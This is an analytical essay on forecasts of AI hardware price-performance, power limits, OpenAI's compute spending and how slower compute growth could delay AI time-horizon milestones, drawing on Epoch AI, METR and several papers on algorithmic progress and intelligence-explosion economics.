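Long-range forecasts usually assume that price-performance will level off at some point. Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report (2020) estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need, based on biological quantities such as the computation a brain does, and when someone could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, she argued that the price of computation would level off after falling by around six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, allowing for smaller transistors, specialised hardware and better economic efficiency.

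Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, which would take 49 years if price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI found for GPUs up to 2021. Little of that improvement has happened so far. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 offered about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as the A100, a chip from 2020, had offered in 2023, which is a gain of a little over half an order of magnitude.

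The assumed growth rate therefore matters much more than the ceiling for forecasts of the next 20 years. Over that period, doubling every 2.46 years gives a 280-fold gain, while growth of 49% a year gives a 2,900-fold gain. Both gains are well below Cotra's ceiling, but they differ by a factor of ten.

*Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, puts the limit much closer. The forecasters used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that two features explained almost all of the progress: the size of the transistors and the number of cores. They extended both trends until each reached a physical limit:

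1. Transistors stop shrinking. The forecasters drew this limit at random from a distribution that never goes below 0.7 nanometres and lies mostly under 3.
2. Designers keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each one, until a core has too few to work well. The lowest number in the data was 600,000.
3. After that, nothing in the model can improve, and speed stays flat.

Across 1,000 simulations, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. In the model, GPU progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

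At the end of 2026 it is too early to say whether the forecast's dates are right, but chips have reached the predicted range of speeds. Nvidia's Rubin does 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, about twice as much as 2022's H100. Doubling in four years is slow. Much of the reason is that Nvidia has focused on lower-precision arithmetic, which runs on specialised matrix circuits that the forecast left out, but the slow pace would also fit a trend that is nearing its end.

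The forecast also measures transistor size by the name of the process node, and the names now exaggerate progress. If every dimension shrank from 2 nanometres to 1.4, twice as many transistors would fit in the same area, but TSMC expects its A14 node to fit only about 20% more circuitry than its 2-nanometre node. On the other hand, the model leaves out stacked chips, which could improve performance after shrinking stops.

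A limit on speed per dollar matters more for AI budgets than a limit on speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, the forecasters say they wanted to predict FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. They still estimate that the final GPUs would provide 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years of use. This looks like a mistake, because a GPU with the predicted speed would perform about that many operations in total over three years. If the GPU cost $1,000, the figure per dollar would be a thousand times lower.

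### When the trend is too slow for the target

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the chip trend to argue that AI able to do nearly all human work at human cost was decades away. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions for such AI to exist by 2043 and got 0.4%. The least likely condition, at 16%, was that running the AI equivalent of one person would cost less than $25 an hour.

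They estimated that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years, mostly through better chip design. The gap is so large that a moderately different growth rate would not close it:

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Gain after 15 years |
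|---|---|
| 27% | 36-fold |
| 36% | 100-fold |
| 49% | 400-fold |
| 115% | 100,000-fold |

The hardware forecast has held up so far. Price-performance rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, slightly faster than a pace of 100-fold in 15 years. Rising prices in 2026 have probably cancelled the difference.

The estimate of how much compute the AI needs is much less certain. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rented for nearly $3 an hour in August 2026. An AI that needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 100,000 H100s and cost $300,000 an hour, which is 12,000 times too expensive. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would be 120,000 times too expensive. But if Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is enough, the AI could run on one H100 and would already be cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this uncertainty by giving 80% probability to requirements within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate, but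 even the bottom of that range is about ten times Carlsmith's figure.

The essay treats hardware progress mainly as a matter of physics. If progress depends on how much the industry spends, a forecast also has to include research budgets.

### Does hardware progress respond to investment?

In *GATE*, progress in price-performance depends on research spending, on how far chips have already come and on how close they are to a ceiling:

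**growth rate = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × share of the way left to the ceiling**

*H* is price-performance, *R* is yearly spending on hardware research, and the share left is measured in orders of magnitude. θ is a constant that makes the formula match recent growth. In this model, hardware progress responds to research spending, but with strongly diminishing returns. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling spending raises the growth rate by only 10% (2^0.14 = 1.10), and a tenfold increase raises it by 38%.

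Further improvement also gets harder as chips get better. With the default φ of 0.077, a tenfold rise in price-performance cuts its growth rate by 16%. The ceiling is five orders of magnitude above the starting point, so the same tenfold rise covers a fifth of the distance and cuts the remaining growth rate by another 20%. After one tenfold improvement, the industry would need about 17 times its original research budget to keep price-performance growing at the original rate.

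The model starts with research spending of $100 billion a year and price-performance growing at 27.5% a year. This growth compounds continuously, so price-performance rises by about 32% in the first year. The table shows how long further gains take if the research budget changes at the start and then stays constant.

| Research spending per year | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
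|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 7 | 19 | 38 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 26 | 53 |
| $10 billion | 14 | 36 | 73 |

If growth never slowed, a thousandfold gain would take 25 years. GATE therefore includes a gradual slowdown, which only rapidly growing research budgets can prevent.

According to the model, even if buyers lost interest and chipmakers cut research by 90% as a result, the next tenfold gain would arrive only four years late. But this result depends on λ, which sets how much a cut in research slows progress, and the evidence for its value is weak. Epoch AI started from an estimate of how human effort improved the chess program Stockfish, because that case had the best data, and then adjusted it for the effect of money on the amount of research work. Users can set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1. At 1, a 90% cut would make progress ten times slower, and the tenfold gain would take a century.

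The smooth formula also fits the chip industry poorly, because a company that can afford only half of a new process node does not get half of its benefits. Small budget cuts might therefore have little effect until one of them makes the next node unaffordable, and that cut might have a large effect.

Price-performance has since grown faster than the 32% a year that GATE assumed. Epoch AI measured growth of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025. Research spending in the model would have to rise about 14-fold to produce that rate. TSMC's research spending, which totaled $30 billion over the five years to 2025, did not rise by anything like that much. The faster growth more likely came from the switch to a new generation of Nvidia chips late in the period and the shorter number formats that came with it. Epoch AI's measure only partly removes the effect of those formats.

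Number formats also affect GATE's ceiling. Epoch AI calculated the ceiling from the most energy-efficient silicon chip that seems physically possible and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. The calculation assumes 4-bit arithmetic for the ceiling but starts from the H100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic for both, the ceiling would be about four orders of magnitude away instead of five. With either format, the cost of computation is essentially the cost of energy once chips are cheap enough.

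### Power and other physical limits

Money takes time to turn into compute. Factories take about two years to build, according to the figures in GATE, and so does a gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI. Larger projects take longer, and Epoch AI guesses in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year. Because these delays accumulate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as recent trends suggest.

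Better chips ease the shortage of factory space, as long as they get more computation out of each wafer. They do less to reduce the time it takes to run calculations one after another. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated in 2024 that this delay would cap a training run at somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP on the hardware of the time. That is 6,000 to 200,000 times as much as Grok 4 used.

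Electricity could become a limit much sooner. When a company can't get more power, its training compute depends on a different product:

**training compute = power for the chips × FLOP per joule × running time × utilisation**

This formula doesn't include the price of chips. If Nvidia halved its prices, a company with a fixed power supply still could not train a larger model, because it could not power the extra chips. It would need chips that do more computation per joule.

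Much of this growth has come from better energy efficiency. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt must have grown by about 43% a year. This is close to the 40% that Rahman found for individual chips.

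OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, about a tenfold increase in two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold over the same period, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Epoch AI worked out this estimate from the power and the specifications of the chips that OpenAI probably used, so it is not independent evidence about efficiency.

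OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Suppose that means 12 gigawatts. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, those 12 gigawatts will do as much computing as 23.5 gigawatts would at 2025 efficiency. If efficiency stalled, OpenAI would need another 11.5 gigawatts, enough to power more than 11 million American homes, to do the same amount of computing.

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100 and 40% utilisation, a nine-month training run there would use 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 28 times as much as Grok 4. A run a thousand times the size of Grok 4 would need about 35 such sites. Epoch AI says the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, so 35 of them would need about 35 gigawatts.

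If the fivefold trend continues, a run of that size would happen in late 2029. It would need about 13 gigawatts if efficiency improves by 40% a year until then, and the full 35 gigawatts if efficiency stalls. All the world's AI data centres together had roughly 35 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares that total to the peak demand of New York State.

Even a company with unlimited money could not quickly get that much power for one model. It could outbid other users for existing electricity, but new power stations and grid connections take years to build. It could also buy more chips and run them slowly at a lower voltage, which uses less energy per operation. But those savings end when the voltage gets too low for the transistors to switch reliably.

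Data-centre owners therefore have good reason to want energy efficiency, as phone makers did. If efficiency stalled and the power available to AI grew 2.3-fold a year, the same rate as the power of the largest data centres, computing would also grow 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. A thousandfold increase in computing would then take 8.3 years instead of 5.9, however much companies spent on chips.

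## How far would slower compute growth delay AI capabilities?

Slower growth in compute could delay AI capabilities by a few months to several years. The delay depends mostly on whether developers can keep improving their algorithms without running larger and larger experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume they can't. On that assumption, AI that can do month-long software tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's compute grew as the company was then planning.

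### From compute to time horizon

The measure of capability here is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a steady rate over those years.

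In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm can train an equally good model with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too:

**time horizon = constant × (A × C)^γ**

**improvement in A per year = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ**

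*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is the compute used for experiments. γ sets how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. The main result follows in four steps, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

1. From the first formula, the horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*.
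2. Dividing the second formula by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.
3. That ratio settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast. If algorithms run ahead of experiments, the ratio falls and progress slows until experiments catch up. In the long run, *A* therefore grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.
4. If training and experiments each get a fixed share of total compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.

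The growth rate of compute, *g*, is multiplied only by constants, so halving it halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute contributes to the horizon in two ways in this model, and a slowdown affects both.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, algorithms improve 4^0.95 = 3.7-fold a year and effective compute grows 15-fold. The horizon therefore grows 15^0.454 = 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months. If compute grows at half that rate, it doubles every year, algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, and the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

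### OpenAI's spending and the projected delays

To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated what OpenAI spent on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They converted dollars into FLOP by estimating which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic chart, the resulting compute estimates have almost the same slope as the time horizon of OpenAI's models.

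For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute after 2030 would grow as fast as in the last projected year. On this path, compute growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

The slowdown therefore barely delays milestones due before 2028 but delays later ones much more. At a 50% success rate, models can do week-long tasks about two years later than they otherwise would, and month-long tasks four years later. At an 80% success rate, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. It is longer because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach month-long tasks remains when the slowdown begins.

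Horizons have lengthened faster since 2024, which shortens all of these waits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about three months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four. At four months, a rise from 16 hours to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work) takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months.

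The table shows how slower compute growth would change that wait. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old rate regardless of how fast compute grows, and that they account for just under half of the growth in effective compute, as λ/β = 0.95 implies.

| What happens to training compute | Months, if algorithms slow down too | Months, if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
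| Growth continues on trend | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Chip price-performance freezes (growth rate falls 19%) | 16.6 | 15 |
| Growth rate halves | 27 | 18 |
| Spending freezes (growth rate falls 81%) | 73 | 23 |

If only chip price-performance stopped improving, AI capabilities would be delayed by about three months, because most of the growth in compute comes from spending. If spending stopped growing, the delay would be almost five years if algorithmic progress depends on compute, and less than one year if it doesn't. The estimate of almost five years is somewhat too high, since algorithmic progress would take a while to slow down after spending stopped growing.

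If the four-month doubling time holds, AI could complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability 13.5 months after mid-2026, in the second half of 2027. That is before OpenAI's compute growth slows in the 2025 projection, so the slowdown would mainly affect longer tasks and higher reliability.

### How well does the model fit?

The relationship between compute and horizon should be the same for any fixed set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. Most of their horizons were estimated from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. It explained 95% when the researchers replaced each model's compute with the least compute needed to reach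 the same training error with the best balance of model size and data.

The largest models did slightly worse than a straight-line trend would predict, which may mean that extra compute brings diminishing returns. In a forecast that allows for this, slower compute growth delays AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. Each further gain takes more compute than the last, so more of the progress has to happen during the years of slow growth. The data cover only two families of models, so it is hard to know whether returns are really diminishing.

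The same slope implies that if the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, effective compute must be growing about 14-fold. After accounting for growth in training compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The estimate is close to the threefold improvement that researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere found in 2024 for the first stage of training, but the interval is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

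The recent acceleration is harder to explain with the model. To shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow about 11-fold a year instead of fourfold, but Epoch AI estimates that it roughly quadrupled every year through 2025. Other factors must have contributed, such as new training methods or more computation per task when an AI system runs. If so, a slowdown in compute might delay AI capabilities less than the model predicts, at least until those other gains run out.

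Nobody can yet check a forecast about month-long tasks directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The example above starts at that limit, so it will be hard to tell a 13-month path from a 27-month one until METR has longer tasks.

### OpenAI now plans to spend more

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the 2025 projection. In early 2026, it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. In a July presentation, projected spending on computing power and infrastructure was about $856 billion by the end of 2030 (CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

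OpenAI's July figure of $856 billion is 43% more than the roughly $600 billion it had given investors in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the February figure covered compute and the July figure also covers infrastructure. All of these totals seem to include running models for customers, which Whitfill and colleagues left out, so none of them can simply replace the projection in their model.

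The timing of the extra money matters more than the total. If OpenAI spent 43% more every year while its compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach each level of compute about three months earlier, but its compute would grow no faster. If it instead spends $50 billion in 2026 under either plan, its spending has to grow by 45% a year to total $600 billion over five years, or by 64% a year to total $856 billion. If price-performance improves by 35% a year, compute then grows 2.0-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.2-fold under the larger one.

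Both rates are far below the fourfold growth of recent years. In the example, AI would take about 28 months to become capable of month-long tasks under the smaller budget and 24 under the larger one, compared with 13.5 on trend.

OpenAI may also change its plans again. Its forecast of its 2027 cash burn rose from about $20 billion in early 2025 to $35 billion that autumn and $57 billion in early 2026, so the company has tended to spend more than it expected. But the July plan depends on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even then, total revenue over the five years would be $840 billion, slightly less than the planned spending on computing. CNA reports that OpenAI is on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March, about when the 2025 projection showed growth slowing.

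### Can better software replace more compute?

In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes almost nine years. At half that growth rate, it takes 17.

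However, error is a poor guide to what a model can do. With the γ of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models, a millionfold increase in effective compute would lengthen the time horizon about 500-fold. Ord also suspects that METR's horizons may keep rising partly because developers spend more on running their models, which the measure doesn't reflect. In that case, the horizon could grow quickly while the work also became more expensive.

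A reply on LessWrong, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, argues that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. But this assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year instead of four- or fivefold. If λ/β is 0.95 and experiments are the bottleneck, algorithms would also improve only about 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute would take 3.5 years to grow tenfold.

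The main model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, with an estimated weight of two thirds in algorithmic research, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff have grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. In this version, the research workforce, human or artificial, would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to offset the slower growth in compute.

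AI might be able to provide that, even though humans can't. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether this would help depends on how much those researchers could achieve without more experiments. They might choose experiments better and learn more from small ones, or they might produce far more ideas than anyone could test.

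In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies raise compute per employee by more than 1% when its relative price falls by 1%, compute and labour are substitutes. If they raise it by less than 1%, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

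The two versions of the estimate give opposite results. In the basic version, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to labour goes with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee, so labour and compute are good substitutes. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Its estimate is close to zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Experiments at the scale of the largest models have become more expensive because their training compute grows about fivefold a year, while the price of compute falls much more slowly.

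The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other work outside the final training runs used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

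Some algorithms improve efficiency only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that developers of the largest models had become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while algorithms for small models had improved at a rate closer to that of hardware. They conclude that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover as well as to use. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that their main method for measuring algorithmic progress assumes equal gains at every scale. If that is wrong, past progress is a poor guide to what better algorithms could achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

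*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute times the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute of 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithmic quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until compute grows.

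They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Past data come from a period of rapid compute growth, so they can't show how successful that search would be.

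Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without any more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort produces 1% better algorithms, because both have been roughly tripling every year. One more point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute, so a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

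The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that a recent model makes them about four times as productive. If models gave them no productivity gain in early 2025, that is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

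This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. One 2026 estimate puts that rate at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With no other change, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

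AI agents also seem to run out of improvements quickly, at least on one test. METR had them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Newer models may keep making progress for longer, and other kinds of research may have more improvements left to find.

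Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more optimistic about software progress once AI can carry out all the research. Using historical estimates for three areas of AI research, they calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half on a constant stock of chips. Their calculation assumes that experiments are not limited by a shortage of compute. In two of the three areas, the estimates are also uncertain enough that progress might fade instead of accelerating. And because the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, some of the gains attributed to software may have come from compute.

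They call the evidence on compute itself mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. Experiments that use less compute, or methods that need fewer experiments, would also help. Later work has not resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only the point at which AI can replace human thinking in research and leaves a full account of compute's role to future work.

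AI companies could measure how much research progress depends on labour and on compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers would barely help, the longer delays in the table above are more realistic.
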